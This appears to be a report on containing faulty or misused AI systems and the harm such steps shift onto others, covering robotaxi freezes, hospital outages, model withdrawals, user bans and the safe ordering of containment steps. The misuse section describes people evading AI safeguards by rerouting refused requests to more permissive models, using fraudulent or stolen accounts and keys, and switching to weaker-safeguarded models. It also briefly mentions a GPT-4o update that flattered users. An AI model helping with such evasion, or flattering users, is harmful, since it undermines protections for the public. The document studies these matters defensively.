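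Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger who called customer service more than a dozen times over half an hour. When he got through, staff asked him to stay in the car. After an hour, with traffic still too heavy for him to get out safely, he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safer place. Baidu's safety stop halted the cars, but nobody could quickly move them or get the passengers out.

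A stopped machine can also become harder to move the longer it sits. After the fireworks in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some sat until their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to remove several vehicles.

Waymo prepared better for a storm that flooded Bay Area streets on November 18 than for the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) describes how the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service at around 11 AM. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. The two events were too different to compare directly, but returning cars to their depots early keeps those cars from blocking ambulances.

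### Hospitals next to a cyberattack

Nobody measured how many San Franciscans the stalled cars harmed, or how badly. Better measurements exist from ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. The best-known study involved no AI, but it shows how the loss of one service affects neighbouring ones.

On May 1, 2021, ransomware infected a group of four hospitals in San Diego County, which accounted for about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges. The group lost its electronic records, imaging systems and telemedicine. Staff went back to paper, ambulances took patients elsewhere, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in a neighbouring group whose computers worked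 normally throughout. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it and the four weeks after full recovery, a total of 19,857 visits:

| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
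| Median stay of patients admitted to hospital | 614 minutes | 822 minutes | 680 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Dameff and colleagues call their figures for ambulance arrivals and patients who left "averages", but the figures make sense only as totals for each four-week period.

When one hospital group lost function, another became overloaded. Visits there rose by 15%, and the number of patients who gave up waiting and left more than doubled. As with the AI servers, a modest increase in load caused a much larger increase in the harm from waiting.

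The study has no comparison region, so some of the increase might have happened without the attack. Visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals had recovered, which suggests that demand was rising anyway. A rough correction is to take the midpoint of the periods before and after as the expected level:

```
expected visits a day      = (218.4 + 239.4) / 2 = 228.9    excess = 10%
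expected ambulances        = (1741 + 1920) / 2   = 1830.5   excess = 29%
expected to leave unseen   = (158 + 260) / 2     = 209      excess = 72%
```

These are smaller than the raw increases of 15%, 35% and 128%, but still large. They may be too low, because some patients could have kept using the neighbouring hospitals for a while out of caution.

The two departments handled 103 stroke alerts during the attack, up from 59 before it, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan stayed about the same, at 18 minutes compared with 19. The extra delay fell on less urgent patients. Patients weren't significantly more likely to return within a week or to be back in hospital within a month. The study didn't measure deaths.

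*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites work by Pham and colleagues on cardiac arrests at hospitals neighbouring those attacked. The share of patients who survived in good condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. But cardiac arrests are rare, and one good outcome among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so a few patients could change the figure a great deal.

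None of these numbers measures the harm from containment alone. The attackers locked some systems, and hospitals often switch off others to stop the malware from spreading. When ransomware hit Brno University Hospital in the Czech Republic, the hospital disconnected its networks while its systems were already failing one after another, according to *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19*. Much of the function would have been lost even if the networks had stayed connected. Shifted harm includes only the harm from losing functions that the attack would have spared, and Dameff and colleagues had no way to separate it from the rest.

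The way patients move when a service stops carries over to clinical AI, but the size of the effect probably doesn't. If a hospital switches off an AI tool that moves scans with signs of a stroke to the front of the queue, radiologists can still read every scan, so the hospital loses much less than it would without its imaging system. Some patients wait longer, mainly at night when few radiologists are on duty. The loss is greater if the hospital has cut staff because it had the tool, or if doctors are out of practice at working without it.

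In San Diego, the neighbouring hospitals could help because their own computers worked. Losing clinical AI could be worse, because if every hospital in a region uses the same AI supplier, they lose the tool together. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a similar case, in which cyberattacks on a supplier of radiotherapy systems affected more than 40 health systems that used its cloud storage. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, had more than 200 cancer patients it couldn't treat for over a week, and it had to transfer patients to other hospitals.

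### Companions and chat models

A person can also rely on an AI system for company. The Replika app gives each user an AI companion, which some users treat as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role play from the app. The companions still answered, but they refused erotic conversations, which had been part of many users' relationships with them.

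In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied users' reactions to an update through online forum posts, surveys and experiments. Many users felt that their AI companion had become someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In other surveys, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

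The surveys and experiments are better evidence than a count of angry posts because they asked people directly about loss. But people who post in a forum about their companion are likely to be unusually attached, and a rating of grief isn't a medical diagnosis. An expected loss may also feel worse or milder than a real one. The research is strong evidence that the distress was real, but it doesn't show how many users became ill or how long the distress lasted.

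For GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, the evidence is mostly complaints. OpenAI removed it without warning on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and others that their work depended on the old model. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That share understates how common the attachment was, because people on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still several hundred thousand people.

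OpenAI was replacing an old product in both cases, so neither withdrawal was containment in the strict sense. But an operator who withdraws a model because it is dangerous will cause the same kind of loss.

Keeping GPT-4o available may have been harmful too. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In October it reported that, in tests on difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, a newer version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Several families have sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its new model was better, but the tests are still a reason to think that some users, including some who hated the change of model, were safer after it.

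Users' distress at losing an AI companion is a harm that counts against withdrawing it, even when withdrawal is right, but it doesn't prove that the companion was good for them. The most attached users may be in the most danger whether the companion is kept or withdrawn, because bad answers and sudden loss both affect them more. To find out which danger is greater, researchers would have to follow the same people's mental health from before a withdrawal until months afterwards. Until then, a planned withdrawal with support for the most attached users looks safer than either cutting them off overnight or keeping the model indefinitely.

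### How to reduce the harm

#### Notice

People can often avoid most of the harm if they learn in time that a system is about to stop. A baker who gets a message that the settings tool is off can set the proving room's temperature by hand, which might save $3,000 of dough for a few minutes of work.

OpenAI gave its users no notice of the first withdrawal of GPT-4o and 15 days' notice of the second. In an emergency, the operator may have only seconds to act, but it can still tell people, as it stops the system, what is off, what still works and what to do instead. The Wuhan passenger spent half an hour trying to get this information. Operators may also have legal duties when they withdraw a system.

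Notice of a shutdown does little to help people who have no alternative. It should also go to those who depend on the system without using it, such as the ambulance service.

#### A manual fallback that people have practised

Most operators can name a fallback, but whether it works depends on staff, skills and records that may have disappeared since they adopted the AI system. The systematic review of hospital cyberattacks describes a hospital in Dax, France, that had to cancel operations because it lost the digital records showing which instruments were sterile. A plan that covered only the operating theatre's own computers would not have included those records.

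Practice can reveal such gaps. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital. According to the paper, this was the first known exercise of its kind at a large German hospital, so practice seems to have been rare. A working fallback also takes time to start. A proton therapy centre described in the AAPM report lost its treatment planning, phones and shared network on a Monday, and was treating 40 patients again by Friday. That is a quick recovery, but patients who need urgent treatment, such as those having a stroke, can't wait four days for a fallback.

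Robotaxis need their own fallbacks. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. These would need to work without the local mobile network, which might fail in the same blackout. A city also needs people nearby who can move a car by hand. San Francisco's officials don't think firefighters should have to do this.

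#### Partial service

Operators can sometimes switch off only the dangerous function. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Riders could still travel on ordinary streets, which for most of them meant a longer trip.

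The Replika change was also a partial restriction, and it caused grief because the companion was still there but different. Some users might have found it easier to lose the companion entirely. So an operator shouldn't assume that removing one feature always does less harm than removing the whole product. Removing one feature works well when users think of the functions as separate, as they do with freeway trips and city trips.

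#### Priority for people who cannot wait

When a fallback can't serve everyone at once, the order in which people are served matters more than the average wait. Suppose 60 robotaxis are waiting for advice, five remote assistants are free, and each request takes a minute. If the assistants answer in random order, a car waits five and a half minutes on average, and the last cars wait 11. If three of the cars are blocking ambulances, answering those three first eliminates their wait and adds an average of only 17 seconds to the wait of the other 57.

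The hospitals in San Diego did much the same when they kept scanning stroke patients quickly while others waited longer. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies handle this badly. Pictures from the blackout show some Waymo cars blocking others, so assistants would have had to free particular cars first. Software that treats each car separately can't work out which cars to free first. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a triage system to rank urgent problems.

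Triage works only if the operator learns who is in danger, and during the blackout the dispatchers who knew couldn't get through. Since July 1, 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A small shared team can meet that limit on an ordinary day, but in a blackout a company needs staff reserved for the emergency line, because requests from the cars can tie up a shared team.

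## Do blocked users take their misuse elsewhere?

Some blocked users take their misuse elsewhere, and organised groups have done so within days. Others give up, lose time or have to use a weaker model. Nobody knows how many move, because each AI company mainly sees its own service.

Criminologists use the term displacement when blocked offenders take their activity elsewhere. A banned user might open another account, switch to another company's model, run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own computer) or go back to working without AI. The ban shifts harm if, for example, a scammer turns to new victims or steals another customer's access to carry on. If the scammer cheats the same victims with a different model, that is missed harm rather than shifted harm.

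A ban can be worthwhile even if most misusers move. Suppose a group of scammers cheats 100 people a month until an AI company bans them all. If 60% of them move to a weaker model and achieve half as much with it, they still cheat 30 people:

```
remaining harm = earlier harm × share who move × share they still achieve
               = 100 × 0.6 × 0.5
               = 30
```

The ban makes things worse overall only if those who move do more damage than the whole group did before.

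### Evidence from crime prevention

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested an objection police have long heard, that crime just moves elsewhere (displacement). They reviewed evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier, such as by tightening security at cash machines. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 contained evidence on displacement, which gave 574 observations. Two reviewers independently checked each observation for displacement and for the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls beyond the project's reach. They found displacement in 26% of observations and diffusion in 27%.

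These figures count observations, so they don't mean that a quarter of the prevented crime moved. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare amounts, the crime that moved to nearby areas was usually less than the crime the project prevented.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by what offenders might have changed:

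| Possible change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Benefits spread mostly from place to place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. Someone who switches AI models is changing method more than place, so the encouraging results about neighbouring streets may not carry over. The same caution applies to *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), which concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and diffusion more likely.

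Diffusion happens partly because offenders don't know how far a crackdown extends, and partly because they decide the crime is no longer worth the effort. Whether they move elsewhere depends on how motivated they are, what they know how to do and what other opportunities are nearby. When police targeted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women quit, having taken up the trade only because it was easy money. Career criminals are more likely to look for other opportunities.

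On these criteria, AI misuse should move more easily than street crime, because other chatbots are easy to reach and take much the same skills to use. A person who asks for something harmful on impulse may still stop at the first refusal, but a business that depends on the misuse has good reason to keep trying.

### Evidence from two Reddit communities

Online communities can also move easily. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that the discussion site Reddit had banned or restricted. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. Both communities set up their own websites. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days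 after, using more than six million posts.

Both communities shrank. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average on the Trump forum and by 73% on the incel forum. The Trump forum also lost active users and attracted fewer newcomers.

But the Trump forum became more toxic. Software rated how abusive its posts were when they mentioned the groups its members were preoccupied with, such as Democrats. The share rated toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Among people the researchers could match by username on both sites, the typical member posted less often than before, but a larger share of their posts was toxic, so the increase wasn't just because the angriest members were the ones who moved. The incel forum's toxicity didn't change significantly.

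If posts about those groups fell as much as posts overall, the number of toxic ones on the Trump forum fell by about a third:

```
posts remaining × relative toxicity = 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64
```

That looks like a net benefit, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not measure whether a small, angry group does more damage offline than a large, milder one. They also tracked only one new site for each community, so they could not distinguish users who went elsewhere from users who stopped.

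The drop in activity probably doesn't carry over to AI misuse. When the forums left Reddit, they lost the steady supply of readers it had brought them. A criminal who writes malware with a chatbot doesn't need readers there, so has less to lose by moving. The rise in toxicity is more relevant. The researchers link it to the loss of Reddit's moderators, and a blocked user who moves to a model with weaker safeguards may likewise get more dangerous help.

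### What AI companies have seen

Many people who misuse AI already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the example of a covert influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. It was linked to the people whose campaign OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's ban drove them to Anthropic, because they might already have been using both services.

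The evidence of displacement is stronger when a company sees how someone reacts to a block. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases, some involving illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects another company's model outputs to train its own model. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for this, and Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second set of accounts. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards kept getting in the way. Its employees switched to an older Anthropic model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

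Anthropic also banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, some of them for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform was back within days. Its developer later changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead.

Moving misuse to a weaker model can still reduce the harm. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, but the weaker model was plausibly less useful.

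Blocking a user may not stop the misuse if the user has already built the system or can proceed without the model. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with engineering, but the finished system ran on a local model and kept working. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

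Criminals can also buy tools that combine several models. The Security Affairs article *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes one called Xanthorox. Its sellers advertised it as a private AI for crime, but it ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source AI. If one supplier cut off access, the sellers might have to replace only that supplier's model.

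Still, people don't always use the alternatives they have. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports on two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT even though they could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't know why. If they found ChatGPT better or easier to use, losing access to it left them worse off.

### Why there is no displacement rate

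Calculating a displacement rate would require knowing what happened to a representative group of blocked users. Company reports can't provide this because they concentrate on notable cases. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose accounts that it had enough detail about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on investigations at organisations that hackers have attacked. This lets Google see some activity beyond its own model, but it still can't follow everyone it bans.

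A company can't tell whether a user it banned has given up or now uses an open-weight model at home, because the user disappears either way. Most known cases involve people who return or get caught by another company. The reports therefore overrepresent persistent misusers and also miss some who moved successfully. Companies could get a better estimate by jointly checking how many of a random sample of banned users reappear on any of their services within, say, three months, though this would still miss those who switched to open-weight models.

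The cases show that a ban rarely stops a well-funded organisation for long. Crime research suggests that many occasional misusers would give up, but nobody has tested this for AI.

### When a ban hits innocent users

A ban can also cut off people who did nothing wrong. A company usually connects its products to an AI model with a key, a credential that identifies the company to the model's provider. The assistant shared by the cold store, the bakery and the lift firm might use a single key. If a bakery employee uses the assistant to write scam messages and the provider revokes the key, all three firms lose access.

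Thieves can put a key's owner in the same position. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks. The attacker's requests look to the provider like the owner's. If the provider revokes the key, the owner's product stops working until the owner installs a new one. If it bans the owner's account, installing a new key won't restore service.

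Other shared accounts belong to unauthorised resellers. Anthropic found one such account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. People may not know they depend on such accounts. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic through fraudulent accounts, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

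Anthropic doesn't say how many innocent people lost access when it banned accounts like these, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of a mistaken ban on a shared account. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise them. The closest documented case is the US government's June 2026 order on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

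The provider can often choose a narrower block:

| What the provider blocks | Who loses out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A key | Everyone who depends on the key | The misuser has another key |
| A user | Only the misuser, if the provider has the right person | The misuser gets a new login, or the key's owner is helping |
| A capability | Everyone with a good reason to use it | Another model can do the same job |

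Blocking a single user is fairest to the others, but the provider has to trust the key's owner to tell its users apart. That would work for the bakery employee, but it wouldn't have worked for the virology platform, because its own developer was getting around Claude's refusals.

Blocking a capability works no matter who is asking, and this kind of block made Zhipu give up on Fable. But it also affects legitimate work, because research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help with vaccines. Anthropic deliberately let its biology safeguard pass some research on toxins and venoms that could lead to either medicines or weapons. It concluded that automatic filters can't reliably tell what such users intend, and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Legitimate researchers who can't pass the vetting would still not have access to those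 capabilities.

### Warnings between companies

Companies can make it harder for blocked users to move their misuse to another service by warning one another. OpenAI told Anthropic about a suspected repeat offender in Kenya. Anthropic investigated, found someone using Claude to mass-produce political posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, and removed the account.

Warnings also help when each company sees only part of a scheme. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It used other companies' models for tasks such as making profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role play, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money from the deception. Anthropic gave the other companies the details relevant to them. But a warning doesn't always keep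 a blocked user out. Anthropic had also warned other AI companies about the virology platform, which still regained access to Claude within days.

A mistaken ban can spread when companies share warnings about users. Suppose a company bans 1,000 users, 50 of whom are innocent, and warns three other companies about them. If the others ban everyone on the list, those 50 people lose all four services. If each of the three investigates for itself and catches four-fifths of the mistakes, each wrongly bans only ten people. Copying the list also makes the case against the 50 look stronger than it is, because four companies seem to agree when only one has looked at the evidence.

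Such mistakes are easy to make. OpenAI says much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or change some code could be innocent or part of an attack. It therefore looks at patterns of behaviour instead of single requests. A list of names leaves out those patterns, so a warning should explain why the users are suspected, and the company that receives it should investigate before banning anyone, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case. A company that reverses a ban should also tell everyone it warned.

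## In what order should containment steps be taken?

Operators should order containment steps so that no step removes something that a later protective step or an unaffected user still needs. Suppose an assistant sets a customer's freezers to minus 8 degrees, and the company that runs the assistant immediately revokes the credential connecting it to the freezers. The assistant can no longer send wrong settings, but the freezers stay at minus 8 because the company needed that credential to set them back to minus 18. The company should have blocked the assistant's commands, corrected the freezers and only then revoked the credential.

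### Drawing the order as a graph

To find a safe order, operators can list the steps they plan to take and ask what each one removes and who still needs it. Every answer gives a "must come before" relation, which they can draw as an arrow:

```
block the assistant's commands → correct the freezers → revoke the credential
```

A safe order exists if the arrows never form a cycle. The operators carry out any step that has no unfinished step before it, then repeat. If they get stuck, every remaining step is waiting for another one, so following the arrows backwards must eventually reveal a cycle. Two steps with no chain of arrows between them can go in either order, or two people can do them at the same time.

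Shared dependencies often create cycles. Suppose a healthy backup assistant uses the same credential as the faulty one, and the repair will take five hours:

```
revoke the credential → repair the assistant   (the freezers can't wait five hours)
repair the assistant → revoke the credential   (the backup's users need it until then)
```

No order satisfies both constraints. Temporarily holding the faulty assistant's commands removes the first, because the assistant can't use the credential to do damage during the hold. Giving the backup a separate credential removes the second. The company would be wise to do both, since the hold might fail.

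The graph omits any dependency that nobody has listed. It also leaves out time, so even if it has no cycle, the order it gives may still be too slow. A simple arrow can't express a condition such as "the bakery needs either the backup or someone who can set the proving room by hand", so the operators have to choose one of the two and draw the arrows for it.

### Safe steps between safe states

Engineers who reconfigure computer networks have studied this problem closely, because they can't change every switch (a device that forwards data) at the same instant. The old and new arrangements may both be safe while the steps between them aren't. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, give an example in which traffic from four groups of users passes through one of three filters. Students and faculty may use SSH, a method of logging in to remote machines,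 but guests and unknown users may not. The engineers want to share out the work of blocking SSH differently:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Guests and unknown users, SSH blocked | Unknown users, SSH blocked |
| Filter 2 | Students, everything allowed | Guests, SSH blocked |
| Filter 3 | Faculty, everything allowed | Students and faculty, everything allowed |

If the engineers begin by blocking SSH at filter 2, they cut off the students who are still using it. If they begin by redirecting everyone, guests arrive at filter 2 before it blocks anything. Only one order works:

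1. Redirect the students to filter 3.
2. Wait until filter 2 has dealt with the student traffic already on its way.
3. Block SSH at filter 2.
4. Redirect the guests to filter 2.

The wait is easy to forget, but it would be necessary even if all the switches changed at once, because data already inside the network would still be subject to a mixture of old and new rules. AI services have the same problem with half-finished answers and queued actions.

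Sometimes no order works. Reitblatt and colleagues mention the case where filters 1 and 3 swap roles. Guests can't move to filter 3 until it blocks SSH, and that must wait until the faculty have left it for filter 1. But the faculty can't move to filter 1 until it stops blocking SSH, and that must wait until the guests have left. Moving the faculty to filter 2 temporarily would break the cycle, if filter 2 has room.

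Reitblatt and colleagues offer a more general solution, the two-phase update. Engineers first install the new rules alongside the old ones, marked with a new version number. Then the switches at the edge of the network start stamping incoming data with that number. Each piece of data follows a single set of rules, old or new, all the way through. The researchers prove that any property of the paths data can take, such as "no guest gets SSH through", holds throughout the change if it holds under both sets of rules.

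Operators can't apply a two-phase update directly to a failing AI deployment, because the proof assumes a safe starting point. The update lets old work finish under the old rules, so a deployment that was warming up freezers would keep doing so. The operators therefore have to hold the dangerous actions first. Once the faulty deployment can do no serious damage, they can move its users as a network engineer would, by setting up the new arrangement before taking down the old one.

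Operators also have to decide when to revoke an old credential, which means knowing when the last healthy job has stopped using it. Network engineers face the same question when they delete old rules. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic two-phase update leaves open how to tell when the last data using those rules has left the network.

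### A full sequence

Suppose the company's assistant now serves several hundred cold stores, bakeries and lift firms, receives 300 requests a second, and begins sending wrong temperatures. The company also runs a second assistant, on a different model, for florists and greenhouses. This backup is limited to 320 requests a second to keep waits short. It already receives 200, so it has room for 120 more. Both assistants use the same credential to reach customers' equipment.

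The sequence below combines the network research with lessons from incidents and official guidance. No published guide sets it out, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Only after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold irreversible actions and correct the freezers | | |
| 2. Hold tainted work | | |
| 3. Limit retries | | |
| 4. Prepare the backup | 2 | Tainted memory could otherwise reach it |
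| 5. Move 120 requests a second; queue or refuse 180 | 3, 4 | Refused clients would flood the service |
| 6. Withdraw the faulty assistant | 5 | Users still need its harmless answers |
| 7. Give the backup a new credential | | |
| 8. Revoke the old credential | 1, 6, 7 | The correction and the backup both need it |
| 9. Save the evidence | 2 | The assistant might otherwise alter its memory |
| 10. Repair and check | 8, 9 | A repair can destroy evidence |
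| 11. Restore in stages | 10 | The fault might return |

The company first stops the faulty assistant from changing settings, booking engineers or making payments. This takes seconds, is easy to undo and can be done without knowing the cause. A member of staff then uses the credential to return the freezers to minus 18. During the hold, bakeries can't get the new settings they need when they change doughs, so the company should tell them straight away to set their proving rooms by hand. They will do this better if they have practised. Lift firms should take emergency calls by telephone.

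Next it quarantines the wrong figure in the assistant's memory, the conversations that have used that figure, and any answers about temperatures. If these stayed active, a customer's conversation history could carry the figure to the backup.

The company should control retries before it starts refusing requests. It is about to refuse up to 180 requests a second. If it refuses them by priority, it will refuse the same ones each time clients resend them, so three retries per request would bring the total to 720 refusals a second. It can configure its own apps to wait before retrying, and have its servers send other clients a retry time.

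Engineers first test the backup on saved requests from cold stores, bakeries and lift firms, and confirm that it doesn't read the memory that holds the wrong figure. Then they move a few users to it before moving the rest.

The most important decision in the sequence is which 120 requests a second to move to the backup. Suppose that of the 300 requests a second, ten concern trapped passengers or freezer alarms, 80 concern other equipment and 210 are questions from staff. The backup can take the first two groups and 30 of the questions. If the company queued the remaining 180 questions a second during a five-hour repair, the queue would reach 3.24 million. If the repaired assistant can answer 50 a second more than it receives, clearing that queue would take 18 hours, and many of the answers would arrive too late to be useful. If the company instead queues only five a second and refuses the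 others with a clear message, it can clear the queue in half an hour.

Once the 120 have moved, the company withdraws the faulty assistant. It lets harmless answers finish, then isolates the assistant by cutting its connections. It leaves the assistant running because switching it off could erase evidence in its working memory.

The company can issue the new credential at any time before it removes the old one, so a free engineer could do this in the first minute. The company then checks the equipment's logs to see which credential each command uses. When no healthy command has used the old credential for a while, the company can disable it temporarily before deleting it. If a greenhouse still runs a weekly job with the old credential, the company can switch that credential back on in seconds for the job.

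Saving evidence can also start early. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists what investigators will want, including prompts, the documents the assistant retrieved, every tool call and recent changes to its configuration. Copying these takes time but doesn't interfere with anything unless it competes with users for the same servers. The copying has to be finished before the repair begins.

### The same steps in a bad order

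Suppose the company revokes the shared credential first and needs 20 minutes to issue a new one. The florists and greenhouses lose control of their equipment, even though their assistant was working properly. If they normally send 40 settings a second, 48,000 settings fail. The freezers stay at minus 8 because nobody can correct them remotely.

The company then sends all 300 requests a second to the backup, which now receives 500 and accepts 320. If the backup treats all requests alike, it turns away 36%, so the florists and greenhouses lose 72 of their 200 answers a second. With three retries, clients make about 1,420 attempts a second by the retry formula given earlier. The transferred conversations still contain the wrong figure. Finally, the company wipes and restarts the faulty assistant, so nobody can find out where the figure came from.

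The 20 minutes without a credential and the 72 answers lost each second are harm shifted onto other users or systems, and the order of the steps caused both. The company had neither loss when it used most of the same steps in the safe sequence.

### The rollback at Knight Capital

Returning software to its previous version can spread a fault. When Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, did this, a fault on one server spread to eight. The case involved no AI, but operators could easily make the same mistake with an AI deployment, because going back to a version that used to work can look like the safest containment step.

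*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how the failure began. In late July 2012, Knight put new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had code for a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on the old function.

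When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated the old function, which kept buying and selling shares because it no longer registered when it had filled an order. Knight's staff didn't know which server was at fault. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders that were still arriving then activated the old function on those servers too.

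In about 45 minutes, Knight's servers turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, and the company lost more than $460 million. The trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other traders paid more or received less, while others gained. Any losses the rollback caused other traders were shifted harm, but the SEC doesn't give separate figures for trades before and after the rollback.

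The graph for Knight's response needed one more arrow:

```
stop flagged orders → remove the new code
```

With no flagged orders coming in, the rollback would have done little harm. Stopping those orders first would also have worked whichever server was faulty, so it was a better first step than one that helps only if the diagnosis is right. Some customers would have waited or gone to another broker.

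Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The head of the SEC's market abuse unit said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. For containment, they also need to ask what would happen if they removed it. For example, an AI company that rolls back to an older model may leave it with tools, instructions and memories written for the newer one. The company should test the older model with them before sending users to it.

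### Restoring in stages

Restoring service can cause a new overload if everything restarts at once. This happened in Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, according to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to its cloud services has permission and is within its usage limits. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and made the program crash repeatedly.

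Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty part of the program everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, such as Iowa, copies of Service Control restarted without a random delay to spread them out, and so many started at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. The engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some traffic to other databases, and Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

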